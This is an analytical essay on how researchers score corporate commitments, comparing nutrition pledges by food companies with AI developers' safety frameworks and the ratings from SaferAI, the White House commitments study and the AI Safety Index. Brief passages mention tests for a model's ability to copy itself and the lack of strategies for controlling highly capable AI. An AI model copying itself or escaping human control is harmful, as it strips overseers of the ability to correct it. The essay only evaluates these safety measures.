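The researchers collect a company's published commitments and invite the company to correct or add to them. They give credit only for commitments that go beyond the law. France has banned unlimited refills of sugary drinks since 2017, so researchers there dropped the indicator that gave restaurants credit for promising not to offer them. This makes sense for judging companies, but it means scores from countries with different laws are not strictly comparable.

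*Benchmarking the nutrition-related commitments and practices of major Belgian food companies* (Van Dam, Reimes and Vandevijvere, 2022) scored 31 manufacturers, supermarkets and fast-food chains. The median was 35% of the available points, and scores ranged from 2% to 75%. *Benchmarking the nutrition-related commitments and practices of major French food companies* (Van Dam and Vandevijvere, 2022) scored 33 companies, with a median of 28%. Scores ranged from 2% for the dairy group Lactalis to 74% for Danone. In *Assessment of the Commitments and Performance of the European Food Industry* (Van Dam, Guillon and colleagues, 2022), the median for 30 companies was 21%.

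Companies scored best on strategy, with medians of 57% in Belgium and 53% in France, and worst on accessibility, with medians of 8% and 6%. A company can publish a nutrition strategy at little cost, but it may lose sales if it removes sweets from the checkout. Accessibility carries 20% of the weight for supermarkets and restaurants but only 5% for manufacturers, so the low scores reduce supermarkets' and restaurants' totals more.

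The scores partly reflect how willing companies were to talk to the researchers. The median for the 18 participating Belgian companies rose from 34% on public information alone to 51% after they supplied more. For the 13 participating French companies, it rose from 38% to 50%, compared with a median of 12% for French companies that did not take part. The French researchers note that extra information could only raise a score. Some of the new material was confidential, so a company could get credit for commitments that the public could not see.

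The European assessment used only public information, which may be one reason for its lower scores. An American study, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)-authorized retailers received a low score*, also skipped the step of asking companies for more information. Some retailers might have scored higher if the researchers had asked.

### Promises compared with products

The studies measured companies' practices separately from their promises. For each company, the Belgian and French researchers calculated the share of products with a healthy Nutri-Score, a label that runs from A (healthiest) to E, and the share that were ultra-processed. They also counted the products that the World Health Organization's European guidelines would not allow companies to market to children.

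In Belgium, Van Dam and colleagues found no significant correlation between promises and these measures. Some companies with weak promises had some of the healthiest products. The French study reports correlations for each type of company, and the table shows those between promises about product formulation and two of the measures. If companies with stronger promises sold healthier food, the first column of correlations would be positive and the second negative.

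| French companies | Number | Correlation with share of products rated A or B | Correlation with share of ultra-processed products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers | 20 | −0.15 | 0.12 |
| Supermarkets | 6 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| Fast-food chains | 5 | −0.56 | not calculated |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, but groups this small can reveal only strong relationships. To be significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.45 among 20 companies and nearly 0.9 among six. The manufacturers' figure of −0.15 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.55 and 0.3. A strong link between promises and products is therefore unlikely among manufacturers, but a modest one is possible. The study provides almost no evidence about supermarkets and fast-food chains.

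The comparison also depends heavily on what each company sells. Bonduelle, which mainly sells vegetables, had a median Nutri-Score of A, while under 1% of products from the chocolate maker Ferrero scored A or B. A vegetable company can score well without promising anything, and a chocolate maker that keeps a promise to cut sugar can still score badly. *A comparison of the nutritional quality of products*, a Canadian study, likewise found that dairy companies tended to score well and makers of sweets and soft drinks badly. If companies with unhealthy products face more pressure to make promises, the comparison could hide a real benefit of those promises.

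The test of marketing promises is even weaker, because it compares a company's promises about advertising to children with the share of its products that are unsuitable for such advertising. A chocolate maker that never advertised to children would do as badly on this measure as one that advertised to them every day. Van Dam and Vandevijvere acknowledge the problem and recommend that future studies record the advertisements themselves.

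Measures of healthiness disagree, as the ESG ratings did. Eckes-Granini, a juice maker, had the highest share of A and B products in the French study, at 95%, but the guidelines would not allow it to market any of its products to children. *The development of a method for the global health community* reports that 31% of products from the world's 25 largest food and drink companies counted as healthier under the Health Star Rating, an Australian and New Zealand system, but only 9% did under the World Health Organization's regional guidelines.

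Van Dam, Allais and Vandevijvere (2022) found in *Assessment of the impact of the Belgian and French food industry* that Belgian companies made stronger promises, but French companies had slightly healthier products. The median share of products rated A or B was 38% in France and 29% in Belgium, and the median share of ultra-processed products was 63% in France and 75% in Belgium. Two countries are too few to show that promises make no difference. France also adopted the Nutri-Score two years before Belgium, which might explain some of the gap in products. Fewer French companies took part in the scoring, which might explain some of the gap in promises.

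### Promises that take years to keep

A company may need years to change its recipes, so a fair test should allow time for a promise to take effect. The Belgian and French studies did not, because the researchers collected the promises in 2019 and 2020 but used product data mostly from 2018. Some of the promises were probably older, but a company's first serious commitment in 2019 could not have affected its 2018 products. In both studies, the researchers say their performance measures cannot capture changes over time and call for research that follows companies for longer.

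In *The relationship between voluntary product (re) formulation commitments and changes in the nutritional quality*, Vergeer, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) studied how the products of 22 large companies in Canada changed between 2013 and 2017. The companies had 6,490 products on sale in the first year and 8,277 in the last. The researchers scored each company's promises and recently reported actions on calories, salt, fat and sugar, and measured how healthy its products were with the Health Star Rating (half a star to five stars). The average rating clearly rose at five companies and clearly fell at one, Danone. Companies with stronger promises did not improve their ratings more than the others.

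Vergeer and colleagues concluded that stronger promises were not associated with greater improvement, but their detailed results are more mixed. Companies with stronger promises on calories, saturated fat and trans fat made slightly more progress on all three. A promise score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 2017 saturated fat level about 4% lower than the general trend would predict. For calories, the difference was only 0.6%.

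The researchers did not count these results as evidence that the promises worked, because their test also required the nutrient to have fallen overall and companies with stronger promises to sell products that contained less of it. The last condition seems too strict, because it concerns how healthy a company's products are, not how much they have improved. But the analysis treated different products from the same company as independent, although one company's decisions can affect hundreds of them. This makes small differences look more certain than they are. The data therefore don't show that promises had no effect, but any effect was probably small.

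The Canadian study also only partly answers the question of delay, because it recorded promises as they stood at the end of 2017, after the second set of product data was collected. Companies that had made their promises that year had no time to act on them. But the score credited companies for reductions they said they had already made, which should have made a link with healthier products easier to find.

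Changes in a company's average star rating can also have little to do with its recipes. Half of the products on sale in 2017 had no match in 2013, and among products sold in both years, the median change in rating was zero at every company. Averages changed largely because companies launched, dropped, bought or sold off products. Mondelēz's average rose from 1.2 to 1.9 stars while the number of its products in the data grew from 45 to 227.

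A better test would take promises with a deadline and check afterwards whether each company had cut salt, sugar or fat by as much as it promised. This would allow for delay and would not penalise a company for selling chocolate. But it would work only for promises specific enough to check, and in 2017 many of Canada's major food companies had no specific, time-bound targets for such cuts.

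## AI developers' written promises scored against a rubric

Many safety promises by AI developers, like those of the Canadian food companies, are too vague to check. Several groups of researchers have therefore written rubrics that break a promise into small items and set out what earns credit for each.

Companies have accepted lists of commitments at a government's request and have published safety frameworks of their own. Fifteen researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge produced an early rubric for the first kind of promise, scoring companies against 42 policies recommended by the British government. No company met more than 82% of them. The centre put its scores in an open spreadsheet so that readers who disagreed could enter their own and see how the totals changed.

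Two later studies are larger and better documented. One measures companies' practice, as far as they disclose it, by looking for evidence that they did what they promised the White House. The other measures commitment by scoring the wording of safety frameworks.

### Eight commitments and thirty yes-or-no questions

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple made the same commitments in July 2024. Companies faced no penalties for breaking them, and nobody was assigned to monitor compliance. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

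The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each based on a passage from the original text, and wrote a test for each. For example, the companies had promised to empower their "trust and safety teams", which deal with harmful uses of their products. Only Google and Inflection earned this point, which required a company to name such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

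Every indicator is worth one point or nothing. Wang and colleagues took this design from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which uses 100 indicators to score annually how openly developers describe the making, properties and use of their models. Yes-or-no scoring leaves less room for judgement but discards differences of degree. For one indicator, a company earns the point only if its red-teaming (attacking its own models to find weaknesses) covers every risk on the White House's list. Amazon described tests for several kinds of risk but none for a model's ability to copy itself, so it got the same zero as companies that described no tests at all.

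The researchers collected the companies' own documents and used an AI search tool to look for more. They ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them then independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and the whole team discussed the other 117 until it settled on a score for each.

Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who decided each point by coin flip would agree on about 50%. The 117 disputed scores average about seven per company, and each is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Each is one indicator ahead of the next, so settling a few disputes the other way could have changed their order. Apple came last with 13%, much too far behind these four for the disputes to close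 the gap.

The average score was 53%, but it varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 23% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
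| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training and are unrelated to the weights in an index. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

Each indicator counts equally, so public reporting carries 23% of the total and rewards for reporting flaws carry 7%. HANCI had the opposite imbalance, with equal weights for dimensions and very unequal weights for indicators. The choice of weights matters less for the AI companies. If each commitment counts equally, the average score falls from 53% to 49% and Microsoft overtakes Google, but the same companies remain the top six.

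Those six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten. Membership itself earned two of the 30 points, because Wang and colleagues counted it as evidence both of sharing information with other companies and of belonging to a forum that shares information on risks. Those two points account for less than a fifth of the gap.

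### When there is no evidence

A company got zero on an indicator if the researchers found no public evidence that it had met it. Wang and colleagues defend this rule on the grounds that the commitments were public and the companies say they support transparency. The rule also gives companies control over their scores, since they can always publish more.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the others may mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept it without saying so publicly. This matters most for model weights, because a company that describes its defences in detail may help thieves. The researchers acknowledge the problem, but note that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so others could probably disclose more without harm.

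Companies got full marks on indicators that did not apply to them. Eight of the 16 companies made no models that produce sound or images, so they got all four points for marking such content. This is a large part of why that commitment has the highest average. The other eight companies averaged 84% on it.

The data firm Palantir benefited most from indicators that did not apply to it. They supplied seven of its 14 points, four for marking content that its models did not generate and three for protecting the weights of advanced models that, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop. Without inapplicable indicators, Palantir's score falls from 47% to 30%, while Anthropic's falls only from 80% to 77%.

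The study gives two averages for protecting model weights, 17% in its summary and 23% in its results, because the first counts Palantir as zero and the second counts it as 100%. With 16 companies, that choice moved the average by six points, even though Palantir doesn't belong in the comparison. It would be better to leave indicators that don't apply to a company out of its total, as the French researchers did when a law made one of their food indicators irrelevant.

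A company can also earn a point on evidence that is real but incomplete. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents detecting child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, because the White House never said what would be enough to fulfil a commitment. They recommend that future commitments define how they can be fulfilled, differ according to a company's role in the industry, and require companies to report on progress.

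### Sixty-five criteria for safety frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. California can now fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. In the European Union, a framework that meets the criteria of an official code of practice helps a company show that it complies with the AI Act.

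SaferAI, a French non-profit, has rated developers since October 2024. Its first ratings scored companies out of 5 on everything they had published. Strong risk management required a score above 4, and all companies fell far short of that, according to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*. For the next round, SaferAI scored only the frameworks. It reasoned that a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a research paper may describe something a company did once. It also argued that counting every document favours large companies that publish a lot.

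*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied the new rubric to the 12 frameworks that companies had published by October 2025. Another six companies had promised a framework at Seoul but published none, and they were left out of the ranking rather than given a low score. Under the White House study's rule, they would have scored zero.

The rubric has 65 criteria in four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds out what could go wrong. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and how it will measure that risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

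Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, depending on how fully the framework addresses it. For external audits, the Emirati company G42 got 90% for committing to annual outside audits of its compliance. Anthropic got 75% because its roughly annual reviews check whether it followed its procedures, not whether those procedures reduced the risk. OpenAI got 50% for outside tests of only its security and safeguards. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning that it might involve outsiders, and NVIDIA got 0%. Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider".

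The next table gives the scores of eight of the 12 companies. The last column is the average of the first three dimensions.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Total | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 20% |
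| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% | 23% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% | 8% |

The median for all 12 was 18%. These totals are low partly because Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their practices. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a minimum acceptable step. The gap between OpenAI's 83% in one study and 33% in the other is therefore due more to the different standards than to any change at OpenAI.

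Cohere's last place partly reflects a disagreement about which risks matter. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the frameworks of Cohere and NVIDIA emphasise risks in particular uses and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere considers the evidence on nuclear risks and on AI systems that act or copy themselves without human control too immature to act on. This counts as an omission under a rubric built around catastrophic risk. But Cohere had the highest score, 75%, for explaining how it prioritises the most likely and severe harms.

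SaferAI combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion to show what is already possible. A company that copied all of these practices would score 54%, three times the median. Every one of them already appears in some company's framework, which answers the objection that the standard is impossibly high. But taking the highest of 12 scores on each criterion tends to select those where the raters were too generous, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The result also shows only that companies are willing to put these practices in writing.

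### The raters' own judgement

The four dimensions count equally, but SaferAI's researchers weighted the criteria within them according to their own view of what matters. Each criterion's share of the total is the product of several weights, and these shares vary widely. The policy on halting development, for example, makes up 20% of a group, which makes up 65% of a dimension, which makes up 25% of the total, so its share is 0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25, or 3.25%.

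| What the framework should do | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Cover the main known risks | 5.0% |
| Publish models of how each risk could cause harm | 4.0% |
| Halt development if safeguards fall short | 3.25% |
| Involve external auditors | 2.5% |
| Consult the public or regulators on how much risk to accept | 0.9% |
| Promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | 0.2% |

None of the 12 companies has made the promise in the last row. Making it in full would raise a company's score by a fifth of a percentage point, even though an outside evaluation is worth little if the company can suppress the result. Readers can find such cases because SaferAI publishes all its weights, but they can't see them in the summary, which lists four equally weighted dimensions.

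SaferAI scored the companies itself, without an outside panel. One researcher scored the first three dimensions for every company, and a second scored governance. Two colleagues then reviewed all the scores, and the group discussed them until few disagreements remained. SaferAI published more than 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions, with the passages it based each score on, so a company or a critic can challenge any score.

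This procedure avoids V-Dem's main problem, because each dimension had a single scorer for all the companies. But a strict or lenient scorer could still distort comparisons between dimensions. Stelling and colleagues found that combining the best existing practices gives a score of 75% in governance but only 39% in risk analysis. They suggest that companies could borrow good governance from older industries, while good methods of analysing AI risks may not exist yet. That is plausible, but a more lenient governance scorer would have produced a similar gap.

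Review by colleagues is also weaker than independent scoring, because a colleague who sees a score of 50% with a page of reasons is more likely to accept it than to reach it on their own. The two scorers in the White House study did not see each other's work first, so their disagreements were visible. SaferAI's discussions would have removed most such disagreements before publication.

SaferAI's scores have changed even for a framework that apparently stayed the same. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American non-profit, used SaferAI's criteria in the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, where Meta got 33% for risk identification. In the later study by Stelling and colleagues, Meta got 23%. They name only xAI and Google DeepMind as having updated their frameworks during the analysis, so Meta's score probably fell because of revised criteria or a stricter reading. In 2026, a new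 version of the study lowered Anthropic's total from 35% to 34% and raised the figure for combined best practices from 52% to 54%.

### Why Meta beats Google DeepMind in one rating and loses in another

SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues report that AI Lab Watch, a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, gives Google DeepMind the same 20% but Meta only 5%, and they attribute the difference to scope. AI Lab Watch treats the framework as one part of a broader assessment. Ratings of this kind also count things such as published safety research and model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities, limits and tests), which SaferAI does not count.

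Meta's framework does better in these ratings than the company's wider record. It describes in some detail how a model could lead to each catastrophe Meta wants to prevent. Meta scored 41% for this risk modelling and 63% for watching for new risks after release, while Google DeepMind scored 13% and 10%. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and the company's safety research can't make up for this because the rating doesn't count research.

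Scope is a good explanation for the disagreement between the two AI ratings, but probably not the whole one. In the ESG ratings, differences in measurement caused more disagreement than differences in scope. The two AI raters may also have judged the same framework differently. Checking this would require comparing the scores each gave the framework alone.

SaferAI's own data also barely support ranking Meta above Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind leads by seven points on risk treatment but trails on the other three dimensions. The two companies would tie if risk treatment had about 32% of the total weight instead of 25%, with the rest shared equally among the other three. Google DeepMind also got only 10% for its policy on halting development, while Meta got 50%. If Google DeepMind had matched Meta on that criterion, it would have gained 1.3 points overall and moved ahead.

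The two studies with published rubrics rank companies more similarly than this dispute might suggest. Eight companies appear in both, and the rank correlation between their totals is 0.86. OpenAI and Anthropic take the first two places in both studies, and NVIDIA and Cohere take the last two. The largest difference is again Meta, which ties for fifth among the eight in the White House study and comes third in SaferAI's. But eight companies is a small sample. Both studies also reward companies that write a lot about safety, so their agreement could come from a shared fault, as it could for the two indices of pandemic preparedness.

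### A framework that the raters helped to write

G42 came third, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. SaferAI discloses in its study that it contributed to the writing of G42's framework.

This is a serious conflict of interest even if every score is fair. SaferAI's view of good risk management shaped the rubric and, to some extent, G42's framework. G42 is the only company with a dedicated risk committee of managers. It scored 90% for that committee and 90% for its external audits. Both may be excellent ideas, but SaferAI's high scores are weak evidence of that because it advised on the text. Raters with no connection to G42 could settle the matter by rescoring its framework.

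G42's rank also depends heavily on the weight given to governance. Meta would overtake G42 if that weight fell below about 14% of the total, and G42 would be fifth if governance were left out. Anthropic's first place depends on the weight even more, since OpenAI would lead if it fell below about 19%.

On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score comes from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Smaller developers may have better ideas. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that a company whose models are further from dangerous capabilities may find it easy to promise strict measures, because it doesn't expect to need them soon.

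### Good wording and bad thresholds

SaferAI's rubric measures whether a framework describes a process and in how much detail, but doesn't measure whether the process would work. A company can score well for setting a threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It can also earn points for hiring auditors who know too little or depend on the company for business.

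A detailed description of safety measures is an uncertain sign of their quality. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, for protecting its models from theft, after describing its security over nearly three pages and naming the encryption standards it uses. Specific claims deserve some credit because they are easier to check than general ones, but a company with better security and a shorter description would have scored lower.

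*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes another rubric, which assesses quality more directly. It grades frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, including whether the measures would keep risks acceptable if the company followed them. The paper suggests applying the rubric through expert surveys, repeated rounds of anonymous expert judgement, or audits. These criteria are better, but readers can seldom judge them from the framework alone, so the grades would depend more on the experts' opinions and on what companies let them see.

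A score for a framework's wording also doesn't show whether the company follows it. In July 2025 xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework promised to share the results of evaluations. xAI's draft framework had also set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. Yet xAI shares the highest score for public reporting on risks in SaferAI's study, 75%, because the rubric credits what the framework says.

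The White House study comes closer to catching such failures because it looks for evidence of what a company has done. But it relies on the company's own account, so it would also miss a company that described its conduct falsely. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders cannot tell a cautious company with a thin framework from a careless one with a detailed one unless independent auditors inspect the companies from the inside.

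California's fines could make frameworks more reliable by giving companies a reason to keep their promises. They could also lead companies to make weaker promises, since "may" is harder to violate than "will". SaferAI's rubric gives higher scores to firmer wording, so the law and the rating may give companies opposite incentives.

### Promises that companies rewrite

A company can also change a promise before it has to keep it. SaferAI compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. xAI first committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but later wrote only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had defined one danger point as AI that substantially speeds up AI research, for example to twice its 2020 to 2024 pace. The next version dropped the number, replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate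 governance function", and allowed the company to compare its risks with those of competitors when deciding whether to release a model.

SaferAI lowered the scores for these passages, so applying a rubric to each new version can reveal weaker wording, but not the reason for it. A company might have learned that its first threshold was badly chosen, or it might have wanted to release a model that would have crossed it. Neither company explained its changes clearly enough for Stelling and colleagues to tell which.

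Anthropic did explain its largest change, the removal of its commitment to pause unilaterally from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 24 February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) recommends that Anthropic reverse the change. The earlier promise was already weaker than it sounded, because version 2.2 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards.

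SaferAI ranked Anthropic first based on version 2.2 of its safety framework, which is no longer in force. Anthropic scored 50% on the criterion for its policy on halting development, which contributed 1.6 of its 34 points. If it had scored zero there and nothing else had changed, it would have fallen just behind OpenAI. Someone who considers a promise to halt development the most important part of a framework would have expected a much larger drop.

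A promise that a company later withdraws may still have done some good. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the earlier policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt somewhat similar standards within months, and that the stricter safeguards the company introduced in May 2025 proved feasible. This is Anthropic's own account, and the other two companies might have published frameworks anyway. But if it is right, a rating based only on the current text misses some of a promise's effect, as well as the risk that the company will withdraw it.

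## AI developers graded by a panel: the AI Safety Index

SaferAI's rubric covers only the wording of safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also grades developers on the tests they run, the harm their products have done, their treatment of whistleblowers and their stance on new laws. Four editions have appeared since December 2024. The latest as of early December, published in July 2026, rates nine companies.

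### How the panel grades

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies' own documents, and the rest from outside safety tests, press reports and a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral did not.

The indicators fall into six dimensions:

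- risk assessment (6 indicators), such as tests for dangerous capabilities
- current harms (9), including safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use
- safety frameworks (4), under the same headings as SaferAI's rubric
- existential safety (4), meaning plans and research for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities
- governance and accountability (4), mainly the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers
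- information sharing (10), which includes signing voluntary pledges and supporting safety laws

The index therefore mixes commitment, practice and outcome. The safety frameworks category covers promises, risk assessment covers tests a company has carried out, and current harms covers results. A reader cannot tell from the total how firmly a company has committed itself.

The institute chose seven outside reviewers: five AI researchers, a scholar of AI governance and the founder of a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each graded only the dimensions that suited their expertise. They gave every company one letter grade per dimension and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each dimension, then averaged the six results with equal weights. An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus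 or minus changes a grade by about 0.3.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
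| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 |

Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, and no company scored higher. It was the only company to publish both the standing instructions it gives its models and a description of how they should behave, and the reviewers credited it for this. They rated OpenAI slightly higher than Anthropic on risk assessment because its tests covered more kinds of risk and involved a wider range of outsiders. Four companies had no safety framework.

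### Changing the weights of the dimensions

The institute publishes totals to two decimals but only letter grades for the dimensions. It rounds averages down to the grade below, so OpenAI's 2.28 became a C although a C+ starts at 2.3. An F in a dimension can mean any score from 0 to just under 0.7. Anyone who wants to try other weights has to work with ranges of possible dimension scores, which the published totals help to narrow.

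The top four places hardly depend on the weights. Meta has a lower letter grade than each of the top three in every dimension, so no weighting could lift it above them. Anthropic's letter grades are at least as good as OpenAI's in every dimension. Both companies got a C+ on risk assessment, so OpenAI's lead there can be at most 0.4. If the other five dimensions had equal weights, OpenAI would come first only if risk assessment made up more than half of the total. Google DeepMind could overtake OpenAI only if the hidden decimal scores behind the letters favoured it on current harms or information sharing and one of those dimensions carried more than half of the weight.

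Fourth place is less secure, because Z.ai got a C- for current harms and Meta a D-. If the other five dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the two companies tie when the weight of current harms is

$$w = \frac{2.64 + d}{2.64 + 6d}$$

Here $d$ is Z.ai's lead on current harms, and 2.64 is six times Meta's overall lead of 0.44. The letter grades imply that $d$ is between 0.7 and 1.3, so Meta would fall behind Z.ai if the weight on current harms rose from 17% to somewhere between 38% and 49%. A reader who cares mainly about harm that people already suffer could reasonably give current harms half the total weight, which would put Z.ai fourth.

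Reducing the weight on current harms has less effect. xAI, which got an F on that dimension, could pass Z.ai only if it counted for less than about 6%, and perhaps not even then. A calculation from the letter grades alone would put that threshold at about 10%, but it would also rank Alibaba Cloud above Z.ai, contrary to the published totals. The letter grades are therefore too coarse for comparisons this close.

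The weights matter so little because most of the grades move together. Converted to numbers, the grades on five dimensions each correlate with the total at 0.94 or more, and those on current harms at 0.82. Companies that test their models thoroughly may also write better frameworks and protect whistleblowers. But the grades would also move together if reviewers' general opinion of a company influenced every grade, as Berg and colleagues found among ESG agencies, or if companies that publish a lot scored well on every dimension.

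Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to matter under any weights. If five reviewers graded governance, one of them raising Alibaba Cloud from a D to a D+ would have added 0.06 to its governance average and 0.01 to its total, enough to tie Z.ai.

### Weights that nobody wrote down

Reweighting the dimensions tests only the part of the formula that the institute publishes. The weights of the 37 indicators are unknown, since each reviewer chose their own and did not have to record them. If reviewers weighted all indicators within a dimension equally, one governance indicator would make up 1/24 of the total and one information-sharing indicator 1/60. But they may have weighted them unequally, and may have weighted the same indicator differently for different companies.

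The Future of Life Institute argues that this discretion lets experts emphasise what they consider most critical. This is reasonable in a field where nobody knows which precautions will prevent a disaster. Fixed weights can also produce absurd results. For example, SaferAI's rubric gives a weight of 0.2% to a promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. A reviewer with discretion could mark down the whole testing programme of a company that made no such promise.

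Panel judgement brings inconsistency, and the grading of military work is a likely example. The institute added military use as an indicator in 2026, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans. Reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, which they criticised for "questionable military engagements" even though the company refused to allow domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. xAI had promised to supply armed forces "without ideological constraints", and Mistral disclaimed responsibility for how its military customers used its systems. Anthropic got the highest grade for current harms. xAI and Mistral both got an F, but the report doesn't attribute either grade to military work. Without the reviewers' weights, it is impossible to say how much military work lowered any of the three grades.

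The institute acknowledges a tension between giving panellists discretion and keeping grades consistent, and says that panellists' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. It also says that its staff cannot verify what companies report and have to assume that it is true. They often cannot distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little, and they leave out how well companies protect their model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Safety culture may count for too little because it is hard to document. Grades for current harms rely largely on benchmarks, which do not capture effects such as people's growing dependence on chatbots.

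SaferAI gave the institute the evidence behind its ratings, but the panel graded the frameworks itself. The panel placed Google DeepMind (C) above Meta (C-), whereas SaferAI scored Meta one percentage point higher than Google DeepMind. Differences in scope explain this reversal less easily than they explain Meta's low score at AI Lab Watch, because the panel and SaferAI both judged frameworks under the same four headings. The frameworks may have changed between the two assessments, or the panel may have valued different parts of them than SaferAI did.

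### Is existential safety the weakest dimension?

The institute calls existential safety the industry's weakest dimension. It writes that no company scored above a C-, but the best grade in its table is a D+. The top three companies' average grade for existential safety is at least a full letter grade below their average for any other dimension.

Some of that gap could come from how strictly the reviewers grade. The Future of Life Institute doesn't say who graded which dimension, and it keeps individual grades confidential to ensure candid assessments, according to the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025). Suppose a company deserves a C (2.0) on both governance and existential safety. Three reviewers of average strictness grade governance, and it gets 2.0. Two reviewers who grade a full letter too low and one average reviewer grade existential safety, and it gets (1 + 1 + 2)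 / 3, or 1.33. The company now seems weaker on existential safety, and so does every other company that the same three people grade.

Differences in how strictly reviewers grade would mostly leave the order of the companies unchanged, as they do whenever reviewers grade the same cases. Strictness distorts the results more at the bottom of the scale, where a strict reviewer can't give a grade lower than F. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, so that dimension does little to distinguish between them.

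Reviewers could easily differ by a whole letter grade on this subject. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the press release for the previous edition, quotes the panellist Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He wanted proof that companies could cut the annual risk of losing control of their systems to one in a hundred million, the standard he cited for nuclear reactors. A reviewer who applied that standard would have to fail every company, while one who asked only for research as good as anyone could currently expect might give the leaders a C or better.

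Other evidence suggests that the weakness in existential safety is real. The reviewers found no explicit strategy for controlling highly capable AI even at the three leading companies, and that judgement depends less on how strict the reviewers are than a letter grade does. The best grade for existential safety was a D in both 2025 editions, although the panel grew from six members in July to eight in December. However, four people have sat on every panel, so the two editions were not independent checks. Existential safety is probably the weakest dimension, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

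### Trends and changes of panel

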